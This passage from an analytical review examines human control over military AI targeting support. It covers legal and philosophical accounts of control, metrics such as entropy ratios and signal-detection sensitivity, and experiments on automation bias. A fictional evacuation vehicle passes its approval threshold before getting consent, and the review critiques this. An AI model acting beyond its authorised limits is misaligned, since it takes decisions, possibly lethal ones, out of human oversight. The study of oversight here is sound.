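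The ICRC also says that states must include decision-support systems in their legal reviews when the systems are part of the process of using a weapon. Klonowska proposed much the same by broadly interpreting Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Such a review could catch a poor design before deployment. But the ICRC does not specify a minimum time or a maximum error rate, so a reviewer would know what to examine but not when to reject a system.

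### Control as tracking and tracing

The legal argument shows that somebody must judge, but it gives little help in recognising whether anybody did. The most developed philosophical answer comes from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who published *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* in 2018. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions:

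- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- Tracing: at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The "system" here includes people and institutions as well as software. If patients return to the clinic, the system passes the tracking test when their return can stop the strike, whether because the software lowers the target's rank or because an analyst intervenes. This account does not require anyone to supervise each step, and having a person press a button does not automatically satisfy it.

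Critics can ask whose reasons count. A government may want to spare civilians while a local commander wants to protect her own troops, and a system could respond to one and not the other. The condition covers only relevant moral reasons, so the dispute becomes which reasons are relevant. For targeting, the law requires at least that the presence of civilians, protected status and surrender each be able to change the outcome.

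Tracing also carries the risk that an armed force could name a responsible officer for each strike simply to have somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system over which they had little control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven guard against this risk by requiring that the person understand the system, and this understanding can be tested.

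An assessor can test both conditions. To test tracking, she would change a morally relevant fact in an exercise, such as by adding patients to the clinic, and observe whether the nomination or the decision changes. To test tracing, she would identify the responsible person in advance and check whether they can explain how the system is likely to fail.

### Powers that only people hold

Amoroso and Tamburrini are less concerned with whether a system responds to reasons (the tracking condition) than with who has the power to act. They separate the quality of human involvement from the powers reserved to people, and give the human controller three functions: to act as a fail-safe when the machine malfunctions, to ensure that somebody is accountable, and to keep decisions about life and death with a moral agent. A well-designed arrangement could satisfy the tracking condition without a person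 approving each attack, but it would not fulfil the third function if nobody took the decision to kill.

Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on five levels of human control described by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the person has only a limited time to veto the program's choice, and at the lowest, nobody is involved. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the higher levels the default and allow exceptions only by international agreement.

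"A human decides" can describe quite different jobs. An analyst who chooses among ten buildings has to compare them, whereas one who approves or rejects a single building may never see the alternatives. A small change in settings can also change the person's role. If a nominated building moves to the next stage unless someone objects within sixty seconds, the reviewer can only veto it, even if the manual still calls this approval.

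This account is easier to apply than the philosophical one, because an assessor can find evidence of powers in orders, software permissions and logs. The assessor would list the actions the system cannot take without a person and check what happens when that person does nothing. The list would cover the extent of a person's involvement but not its quality.

### Judgement that already includes the machine

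Klonowska objects to the word "control". On the 2023 panel, she said that it implies that humans are superior to the machine and that the person stands outside the process, judging the situation independently. In practice, she argued, nobody can fully separate people's influence on a decision from the machine's. The word also suggests that control is either present or absent, and that designers could guarantee it by meeting a fixed list of conditions.

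The warehouse example shows why this objection is serious. By the time the commander asks whether the clinic is in use, software has already singled out a building, drawn a map and calculated an estimate for her. She exercises real judgement, but she forms it after seeing the software's output, so she has no independent judgement to compare with that output.

Human and machine contributions can still be partly separated. A headquarters could ask analysts to record their own assessment before they see the software's score. It could also give the same files to two groups, one with the software and one without. Comparing the groups would show how much the software shifts decisions on average, though it could not divide a single decision into a human part and a machine part. On the panel, Davison defended the older vocabulary for a different reason, arguing that a focus on human control or agency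 anchors the discussion in legal and ethical responsibilities. A purely descriptive account of interaction could leave out who is accountable for the result.

On Klonowska's account, an assessor would have to watch people work with the system in different circumstances, for example when they have one hour and when they have five, and note how their questions and decisions change. Certifying that the conditions for control exist would not be enough. The assessor would also have to repeat the observations, because people's habits change as they get used to a tool.

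In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), Ingvild Bode, who co-wrote the 2024 study of decision support with Nadibaidze, describes agency as distributed, meaning that people and machines together shape what gets done. They interact in several places and through several networked systems. Bode therefore warns against treating the difficulties of this interaction as straightforward problems to solve and regards them as foundational operational, ethical and legal challenges.

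Bode extends Klonowska's point about the individual user to the whole decision chain. The analyst who flagged the warehouse may have worked with one program, the lawyer with another and the commander with a display that combined their results. Each person could act sensibly while all three relied on the same faulty phone data, a problem that a better interface for the commander would not fix.

Even if people share agency with a machine, it does not follow that they share responsibility with it. A weather forecast can influence a ship's captain without being to blame for a wreck, and under the legal argument people remain responsible however much the software influenced them. The difficulty is deciding which person should be held responsible when many contributed a little. Bode's account is more useful for showing where influence enters than for answering that question.

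Anyone assessing involvement on this account would need to follow a nomination through every location and program it passed through. At each point, they would record which options were removed, by whom or what, and whether anyone could have recovered them later.

### Command in place of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, also find "control" too restrictive, but their concern is that it limits what autonomous systems can do. They identify four elements common to existing definitions of meaningful human control: trained users with clear information, enough time and means to intervene, a well-tested and predictable system, and a framework for accountability. They argue that constant supervision sacrifices the speed that makes the machines useful and depends on communication links that an enemy can disrupt.

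Hepworth and colleagues would extend mission command to machines. In this established military practice, a commander explains the purpose of a mission, the outcome she wants and the risks she accepts, and her subordinates decide how to achieve it. The philosopher Kate Devitt introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a scheme for giving autonomous systems instructions in advance. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on the relationship between a commander and her subordinates.

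In their fictional example, an unmanned ground vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander considers three routes, chooses a partly concealed one and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must notify her with a recommendation if a detour would lengthen the journey by more than 5 per cent. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it has entered a communications dead zone, so it takes the detour without an answer. The commander approves the change afterwards, and the soldier reaches surgery.

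Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success for mission command, because the vehicle served the commander's purpose when it could not contact her. The case also exposes a weakness in their account, because the 5 per cent threshold was one of the few limits that anybody could check, and the vehicle crossed it before receiving approval. That seems sensible for an evacuation. But if a targeting system added a building outside its authorised area because striking it seemed to serve the commander's purpose, approval after the strike would come too late to protect anyone.

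Mission command also relies on mutual trust. The authors concede that a machine cannot provide this, but argue that a commander can instead have confidence in a tested system within defined bounds. That is reasonable for a vehicle on a known type of terrain, but harder to justify for judgements about civilians, because conditions in a new war may differ greatly from those of the tests.

Hepworth and colleagues say their concept applies to all military AI, including decision support. For example, a commander might tell a system to search one district for rocket stores and exclude any building near a clinic. To judge whether she was really in command, an assessor would compare her written intent and limits with the system's log. The assessor would focus on entries where the system reached a limit, checking whether it stopped, whether it prompted the commander, and whether she could still refuse.

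### Agents and the loss of initiative

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, sees danger in the abilities that meaningful human command depends on. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Davidovic is concerned with agents built on large language models, in which the model plans a series of steps, uses tools such as databases or sensors, examines the results and tries again until it reaches its goal.

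She identifies four features that make these agents attractive to armed forces. They can act without being instructed to, for instance by directing another sensor at a target. They interpret reports, images and spoken orders. They break a broad goal into smaller ones, and they use a memory of earlier events to reassess new ones. In one of her examples, a commander says that a hostage may be in one of several trucks. The agent finds that three cameras recorded a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer.

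Each feature gives the agent a choice that a person used to make. The agent decides when the evidence is sufficient and when to consult somebody. It also turns the commander's intent into tasks she never saw. Hepworth and colleagues describe a similar translation of intent into tasks as disciplined initiative, while Davidovic regards it as a change to the intent itself.

Her argument starts from the minimum standard that a person's judgement must be part of the explanation of why an attack happened. She holds that the selection and combination of data often explain why a force struck one target and not another. She concludes that if an agent selected and combined the data, a decisive part of the process lacks the human judgement that current policy proposals require, and a final human approval does not restore it.

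Davidovic illustrates this with a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld video evidence of his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the mistake came from the officer's selection of evidence. The example is persuasive in showing that a final signature is a weak safeguard. But the officer is human, and commanders have always depended on analysts who leave things out. Davidovic therefore has to show that an AI agent's selections are harder to question than an analyst's. She points to the randomness and opacity of language models, their changing memory and the number of steps involved, and says that people could not supervise all this in real time without help from more AI.

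Even if that is true of every step, a reviewer can find an alibi without repeating them all. If the agent must keep the data it rejected, and an analyst has time to search it for evidence against the nomination, the analyst's judgement can still help to explain the result. Whether analysts can do this at the pace of a real campaign is an empirical question, and Davidovic argues mainly from hypothetical cases. She acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's program for merging sensor data, runs on such an agent. As evidence of a move towards such agents, she cites the American military's AI strategy of January 2026, which promotes agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

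Davidovic considers a ban on these uses unrealistic. She recommends relying less on human judgement as a safeguard where it cannot be effective, and more on testing and on fixed limits that no language model interprets. This conflicts with the ICRC's position, which implies that armed forces should not use the system in any part of the process where a person cannot make the legal determination.

Her standard is demanding to assess. After a strike or exercise, an assessor would have to reconstruct why one target was put forward and another was not. This would require the agent's record of the data it discarded, the sub-goals it set, the memories it used and the times it consulted a person. If the assessor could fully explain the choice without mentioning any analyst's or commander's thinking, the human approval at the end would not meet her standard.

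## Ways to put a number on human involvement

Davidovic's standard requires an assessor to reconstruct individual decisions, which is slow and makes it hard to compare two headquarters or to tell whether a software update has changed what people do. Those comparisons need numbers. Engineers have long used scales that rate how much of a task is left to people. A newer measure, from information theory, calculates how much of the final decision the machine's output does not explain. Psychologists measure how well people tell a machine's right answers from its wrong ones, and of the three measures this comes closest to capturing the quality of involvement.

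### Levels of automation and of control

The best-known engineering scale has ten levels. At the lowest, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it suggests one option and carries it out if a person approves. At the highest, it decides and acts while ignoring the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

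The result is a profile instead of a single level. In the warehouse case, gathering and analysis would both rate high for automation, because software collects the images and phone data and flags the building. The choice would rate somewhere in the middle, because the software proposes a building and the commander decides. If a pilot releases the bomb, the action would rate low. If the headquarters then bought a program that also matches a weapon to each target, only the rating for choice would rise. An assessor who gave the whole system one number could easily miss that change.

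The ratings are ranks, so level six is not twice as automated as level three, and an average of the four ratings has no clear meaning. A higher level of automation doesn't always leave people with less control. A program that marks every clinic near a proposed target automates more of the analysis, but it also gives the commander better grounds to reject the target. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it.

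The usual scale for weapons is Noel Sharkey's five levels of control. Sharkey (2018) evaluates each level in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. His ideal is the top one, where a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. He could accept a person choosing from a machine's list, provided somebody shows that the person really deliberates, but he warns that people are tempted to take the first item on a ranked list.

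He rejects the next level down, at which a program selects one target and a person approves it. He argues that this encourages automation bias, citing an experiment with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles. He also rejects a time-limited veto, because the attack goes ahead unless someone objects, and this undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

On this scale, a commander who receives only the warehouse as a nomination is working at an unacceptable level. If the same software showed her three buildings, she would move up one level, even if two of them were obviously poor choices and she spent less time on the file. Automation bias is a good reason to distrust single nominations, but a reviewer with half an hour and the original images may still check one building better than someone who picks from ten in a minute.

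Sharkey's scale also mixes extent with quality. At the top level, he expects the person to know the target area fully, notice changes, stay mentally engaged and have enough time to think. Amoroso and Tamburrini's adaptation describes the top level as a human selecting the target and initiating the attack, and leaves out deliberation. An officer who selects targets and initiates attacks carelessly would reach the top level of their version but not his, so an assessor has to state which version she used.

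Scales like these are easy to apply, because an assessor can usually find the level in manuals, orders and software permissions, but they show little about how people behave. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the same difficulty with the European Union's AI Act, where regulators must choose between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take a lot of resources.

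### The share of the decision that the machine does not explain

Suppose an observer knows everything that the machine measured and concluded about each building, but nothing about the human reviewers. If the observer can predict every attack, the reviewers have added nothing of their own. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) turns this idea into a formula.

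The formula relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An outcome that goes either way equally often has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. For an outcome with several possible values, entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each value. Douer and Meyer define human responsibility for an action Z as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

The Y terms are the machine's measurements, its analysis and the action it selected. The numerator is the observer's remaining uncertainty about the action taken once these are known, and the denominator is the uncertainty before they are known. For a machine that labels each case and a person who decides, the formula reduces to H(Z | Y) / H(Z), where Y is the label and Z is the action taken. The ratio is 0 if the label fully determines the action and 1 if the two are independent.

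"Responsibility" here means causal contribution, averaged over many cases. It is not legal liability, and it does not apply to a single strike. Douer and Meyer worry that people may take the blame for outcomes they hardly influenced, and they offer the ratio partly to expose such cases.

They applied it to a simplified weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who makes the final decision. The operator and the machine each observe a different property, such as an object's appearance and its electromagnetic signature. Each has a sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), which is the distance between the average evidence from targets and the average evidence from non-targets, measured in standard deviations. An operator or machine with a d′ of 0 cannot tell targets from non-targets.

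If the machine's sensitivity (d′) is more than double the operator's, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent, and if it is more than triple, her share is close to zero. If the machine's d′ is less than a third of hers, she is almost fully responsible. When the two are equal, her share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are high, but 60 to 80 per cent if both are low, because a weak machine adds little to her own information.

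These results assume that the operator and the machine's designers weigh errors alike. If they don't, the operator's share can rise sharply, because a cautious operator will overrule an aggressive machine even if it has better information than she does. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, her share is normally under 10 per cent, but it reaches 40 to 50 per cent when her threshold for attacking is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's.

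Douer and Meyer conclude that demands for a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", since a person with full formal authority may contribute almost nothing. That is a fair warning about the extent of human involvement, but a low ratio is not a fault in itself, because it is sensible to follow a machine that performs much better than a person. An armed force could raise its officers' ratios by giving them a worse machine, without improving human involvement.

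The formula also assumes that the combined system is stationary and ergodic, meaning that its behaviour does not drift and a long enough run of observations is representative. In the weapon example, Douer and Meyer further assume that the operator is rational, knows exactly how capable the machine is, and has information uncorrelated with the machine's. All of these assumptions are harder to meet in war. For example, software updates change the machine, and an informant's report that the operator relies on may already be in the machine's data. Douer and Meyer recommend treating the results with caution when the assumptions fail, and repeating the calculation over time.

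Their model also leaves out time, so a weapon that waits for approval can get the same ratio as one that proceeds unless someone stops it. Sharkey ranks the second arrangement, a time-limited veto, below the first. His ranking is the better guide when the person has only seconds to respond, because in many cases the default will take effect before they act.

The result also depends on which records are used. Many headquarters would have a log of nominations and approvals but not of the buildings that the software passed over. The label in such a log is always "target", so it cannot explain why the decisions differ. A reviewer who rejected one nomination in a thousand would get a ratio of 1, the maximum, while the formula gives zero divided by zero for a reviewer who approved everything. An assessor needs a sample of the cases that the software did not nominate, or at least a score that varies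 between nominations.

Asking reviewers how responsible they felt would not fill this gap. In the experiments reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), people's sense of responsibility did not depend mainly on how much they had actually contributed.

### Three reviewers and one machine

Sensitivity can also describe how well a person catches a machine's errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach oversight in this way, using signal detection theory, which psychologists and radar engineers developed for decisions based on noisy evidence. The signal is a wrong output. A reviewer who objects to a wrong output scores a hit, and one who objects to a right output raises a false alarm. The formula is

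d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The theory treats the reviewer's readiness to object as a separate quantity, the criterion. This separation is useful because a reviewer who objects to everything catches every error without being able to recognise any.

In an invented test, a machine labels 1,000 buildings according to whether they store rockets. It labels 500 "target" and 500 "not target", and 10 per cent of the labels in each group are wrong, 100 in total. Three reviewers check the same buildings. Reviewer A accepts every label. Reviewer B reverses 60 per cent of the wrong labels and 5 per cent of the right ones. Reviewer C reverses 10.5 per cent of all labels at random.

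| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels reversed, out of 100 | 0 | 60 | 10.5 |
| Right labels reversed, out of 900 | 0 | 45 | 94.5 |
| Errors left | 100 | 85 | about 184 |
| Share of all labels reversed | 0% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Entropy ratio | 0 | about 0.48 | about 0.48 |
| d′ for the machine's errors | cannot be calculated | about 1.9 | 0 |

B and C overrule the machine equally often, and Douer and Meyer's ratio is the same for both. In each case, half of the final decisions are "target", so the total uncertainty is one bit, and about 0.48 of a bit remains once an observer knows the machine's label. But B makes 15 fewer errors than the machine, while C makes about 84 more. The ratio depends on how often people depart from the label and doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

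More extreme cases show more clearly that a measure of extent cannot stand in for a measure of quality. A reviewer who ignored the machine and tossed a coin for each building would get the maximum ratio of 1 and leave about 500 errors. One who reversed every label would get 0 despite disagreeing with the machine 1,000 times, because an observer could predict each decision perfectly from the label. Douer and Meyer exclude such reviewers from their weapon example by assuming a rational operator. An assessor cannot assume this, because she is partly trying to find out whether the reviewer is using good judgement.

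Reviewers with the same d′ of 1.9 can also leave different numbers of errors. Under the standard model, a reviewer who matched B's d′ but reversed labels less readily would catch only about 42 of the machine's errors and introduce only about 16 new ones. She would leave about 74 errors, fewer than B. An assessor who reported only d′ would miss this difference, which a change of instructions might correct more easily than training would.

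For Reviewer A, d′ cannot be calculated, because a rate of zero has no finite position on the normal curve. Analysts sometimes adjust such rates slightly to get a number, but the adjustment does not explain why the rate was zero. A may have noticed no errors, or may have noticed fifty and thought it unwise to object. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which requires knowledge of what the system is doing, from intervention, which requires the opportunity and resources to stop or change it. Reversals depend on both. If reviewers also record privately which labels they doubt, an assessor can tell whether a reviewer missed the errors or noticed them but did not feel free to object.

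### Appropriate reliance

Researchers who study people working with AI more often use the term "appropriate reliance", which means following the AI's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. In the invented test, B over-relied in 40 cases and under-relied in 45.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found no settled set of measures. Some studies also reported how often people agreed with the machine or switched to its answer, but Raees and Papangelis point out that neither figure shows whether the reliance was appropriate. Trust ratings don't show this either, since people may trust a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

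Counting over- and under-reliance has a weakness of its own. When B accepts a right label, she may have learned something from the machine or she may have reached the same answer already. To separate these cases, researchers ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. They then calculate two proportions:

- Relative AI reliance: among cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
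- Relative self-reliance: among cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

Suppose B had recorded her own view of all 1,000 buildings before seeing the machine's labels. She was right about 795 of them and disagreed with the machine about 255. In 180 of those disagreements the machine was right, and she switched to its answer in 135, so her relative AI reliance is 75 per cent. In the other 75 she was right, and she kept her answer in 60, so her relative self-reliance is 80 per cent. An assessor can now see that B gave up a correct view 15 times because of the machine, which her final answers alone would not have shown.

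An overall score can hide how well people tell right advice from wrong. In an experiment with advice from an AI that combined several kinds of data, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When a machine is mostly right, people can raise their overall score by following it more often. Reviewer C, for example, would go from about 82 to 90 per cent correct by accepting all of the machine's advice.

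Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, identify a contradiction in the usual definition of over-reliance. A reviewer might accept 70 of a machine's 100 wrong labels and reverse 50 of its 900 right ones. Accepting wrong labels causes 70 of her 120 errors, so by the usual definition her main problem is over-reliance. But she would have made only 100 errors by accepting every label, which suggests she relied on the machine too little.

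Guo and colleagues measure reliance and discrimination separately. The reliance level is how often a person follows the machine when the two disagree. It measures the extent of human involvement, and they compare it with the level an ideal decision-maker would choose. Discrimination is how well the person identifies the disagreements in which following the machine is the better choice. They express the loss from a poor reliance level and the loss from poor discrimination each as a share of the largest improvement that human and machine together could make over the better of the two working alone.

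B's figures illustrate this, on the simplifying assumption that an ideal reviewer could always tell from the file who was right. B and the machine were both wrong about 25 buildings, so combining their answers could get at most 975 correct. The machine alone gets 900, so the possible gain is 75, of which B achieved 15. She followed the machine in 150 disagreements, but it was right in 180. A reviewer who also followed it 150 times, but chose those cases perfectly, would get 945 correct. B's reliance level therefore accounts for 30 of the 60 correct answers she missed. She missed the other 30 because she followed and overruled the machine in the wrong cases.

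A colleague who had the same first views and also followed the machine in 150 disagreements, but picked them at random, would leave about 143 errors. That is more than the machine alone would leave, even though her reliance level would be the same as B's. This method is the best available for separating the extent of involvement from its quality, but it works only if people record a view before they see the advice.

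### Decisions without a known right answer

Every measure of quality described here compares a decision with a right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly tested these measures on tasks with a fixed answer and a yes-or-no choice, and that 20 of the 22 studies used novices. The designers of a targeting exercise know which buildings hold rockets, so they can score each decision. In war, if a reviewer rejects a nomination and nobody investigates the building, no one learns whether she prevented a mistake or left a rocket store standing. The strikes that went ahead are not a fair sample of her decisions, because they exclude the nominations she rejected.

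Proportionality is even harder to assess because reasonable commanders can disagree about it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly notes that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. An assessor could ask a panel of experienced officers and lawyers to judge the same files and use their majority view as the standard. The resulting d′ would measure agreement with the panel, so a low value could reflect either poor judgement or a defensible difference of opinion.

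An assessor can still score the parts that have right answers, such as whether the commander noticed the smaller bomb or the report of people sleeping in the clinic, and leave the final weighing unscored. Anyone who reads the resulting number as a score for the whole proportionality decision will be misled.

### Errors with different costs

The three-reviewer test counted all errors equally. Wrongly approving an attack may kill a family, whereas wrongly refusing one leaves rockets in place, which may also cost lives but often leaves time for another look. Signal detection theory can take account of this difference. Douer and Meyer give the best threshold for attacking as

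β* = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)]

P is the proportion of candidate buildings that are real targets. The V terms are the values of correctly refusing (TN), wrongly attacking (FP), correctly attacking (TP) and wrongly refusing (FN). Errors have negative values. The threshold β* is how many times more likely the evidence must be if the building is a target than if it is not, to justify attacking. If half the buildings are targets, correct decisions have a value of zero and a wrong attack is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 10. If only one building in ten is a target, it rises to 90.

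The weights can reverse the ranking of reviewers. Reviewer D checks only the 500 buildings labelled "target". She reverses 45 of the 50 wrong labels there, but also 90 of the 450 right ones. She never looks at the 50 rocket stores that the machine missed, so she leaves 145 errors in total, more than A, who did nothing. But only 5 of D's errors are wrong approvals, compared with 50 for A and about 43 for B. D does better than A if a wrong approval counts more than twice as much as a wrong refusal, and better than B as well if it counts more than about 2.6 times as much.

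Guo and colleagues' method can also include such weights, because it uses the value of each outcome instead of a count of mistakes. But somebody has to choose the weights, and humanitarian law does not set the relative weight of a wrongly attacked home and a missed rocket store. Designers, operators and governments may choose differently. If assessors report wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, readers can apply their own weights, and an armed force cannot hide a rise in wrong approvals behind a larger fall in wrong refusals.

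## Experiments on people who decide with machine advice

An assessor needs cases with known right answers to score a reviewer, and few wartime cases have them. Researchers can create such cases in a laboratory or an online survey. They give people a task and advice that is sometimes wrong, then record whether people follow the advice.

This research predates the current generation of AI. In 2004 the engineer Mary Cummings published a paper on automation bias in time-critical decision aids, and the Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cites against single nominations comes from the same line of work. Horowitz and Kahn observed in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) that studies of automation bias had often dealt with older forms of automation, concentrated on pilots or used small American samples.

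Most of the recent experiments follow the procedure described earlier, in which a participant answers a question, sees the advice and answers again.

### Cadets and the public at the same task

Horowitz and Kahn recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and the pictures hid features partly or completely. They then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer.

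The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the advice was correct. In some rounds, participants received no advice. Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. This figure measures how much the advice influenced people, but it is not a rate of automation bias, because it includes changes from wrong answers to right ones.

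Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of these rounds, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. When the researchers considered only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI, the predicted rates were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets.

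Wrong advice therefore misled the cadets less than half as often as the public, which is encouraging for armed forces. The reason is less clear. West Point's teaching about AI and decisions under pressure may explain the difference, but the groups also differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. The cadets were all American and 72 per cent male, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43 per cent male. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested or conscientious.

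The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, and guessing between the two possible answers would have averaged 50 per cent. A person who is guessing loses little by following an adviser. In the full public sample, people who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after AI advice, while those who got them all right changed 18 per cent. Kahn and colleagues still found a gap between cadets and the public after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

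Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would mean that the cadets were no better than the public at accepting help. That figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers counted anyone who did not switch after correct advice as rejecting it, and their totals suggest that this included people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis contains 1,592. The advice would have been correct in about half of those, or roughly 800, so the 718 recorded rejections would be about 90 per cent of them. Many of these participants had probably been right from the start. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence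 in one's own answer.

The researchers could test only whether people follow a wrong recommendation, not whether they miss something the machine failed to flag. Cadets answering a twelve-minute survey for a small course credit are also quite different from officers with years of service and a queue of real files.

### Random disagreement in a simulated drone strike

Other participants deferred to a machine far more often. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and say how confident they were. A robot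 that described itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

Participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online when the robot disagreed, but almost never when it agreed. In the laboratory, 72.1 per cent of first answers were right, but only 53.8 per cent of final answers were right after a disagreement. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants reversed their decisions about firing at similar rates.

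The laboratory figures allow a rough estimate of how well people chose when to give way. Let r be the share of right first answers that they reversed, and w the share of wrong ones. If first answers were as accurate before a disagreement as they were overall, then

0.721r + 0.279w = 0.583 (all reversals)

0.721(1 − r) + 0.279w = 0.538 (right final answers)

This gives r ≈ 0.53 and w ≈ 0.72. Participants corrected nearly three-quarters of their mistakes but also abandoned more than half of their right answers. They changed their answers more often when they had been wrong, so they did not follow the robot blindly, but they were not very good at telling whether they had been right.

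The experimental design accounts for much of the damage. Because the robot disagreed whether or not participants were right, and most of their first answers were right, about 72 per cent of its objections in the laboratory were mistaken. A useful system would object mainly to wrong answers, and deferring to it would often help. Participants, like many reviewers in war, also received no feedback, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was worthless.

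These reversal rates are not directly comparable with the 23 per cent in the aircraft task, because Horowitz and Kahn counted changes after all advice, including advice that agreed with the participant. Their advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted about half of the first answers. Even if every change followed a contradiction, people changed only about 46 per cent of the disputed answers.

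The remaining gap may come from what participants could check. In the easier aircraft rounds they had a guide and could see enough features to work out the answer, while in the drone task they had only their memory of an image shown for less than a second. In the laboratory, the drone participants' confidence averaged 55 out of 100. Those who kept their answer despite the robot's objection had started at about 66, and those who changed it at about 49. An analyst who receives a score and a cropped photograph is in some respects closer to the drone participants than to the cadets.

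Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real targeting, and their participants had no relevant expertise. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so its results do not show that people yield more to a machine than to a colleague. When researchers did make that comparison, the West Point cadets changed their answers at nearly the same rate for an AI as for a human analyst. Some of what looks like automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice.

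### Advice on a moral trade-off

Many decisions about civilian harm have no answer that a researcher can look up, unlike whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied advice on one such decision with 62 US military cadets. The cadets took part in command-and-control exercises for three months, 41 with a humanlike robot as adviser and 21 with a human. Both kinds of adviser helped gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats.

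Each cadet then considered an imaginary war with five options. These ranged from about six million deaths, with all the soldiers dying and all the civilians surviving, to about four million, with all the civilians dying and all the soldiers surviving. The cadets made a choice, received written advice to minimise total deaths, and chose again. They then received the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and made a final choice.

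After the initial advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice: 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 returned to their original choice. By the end, about a third of the 62 cadets protected civilians more than they had at the start, and only one protected them less.

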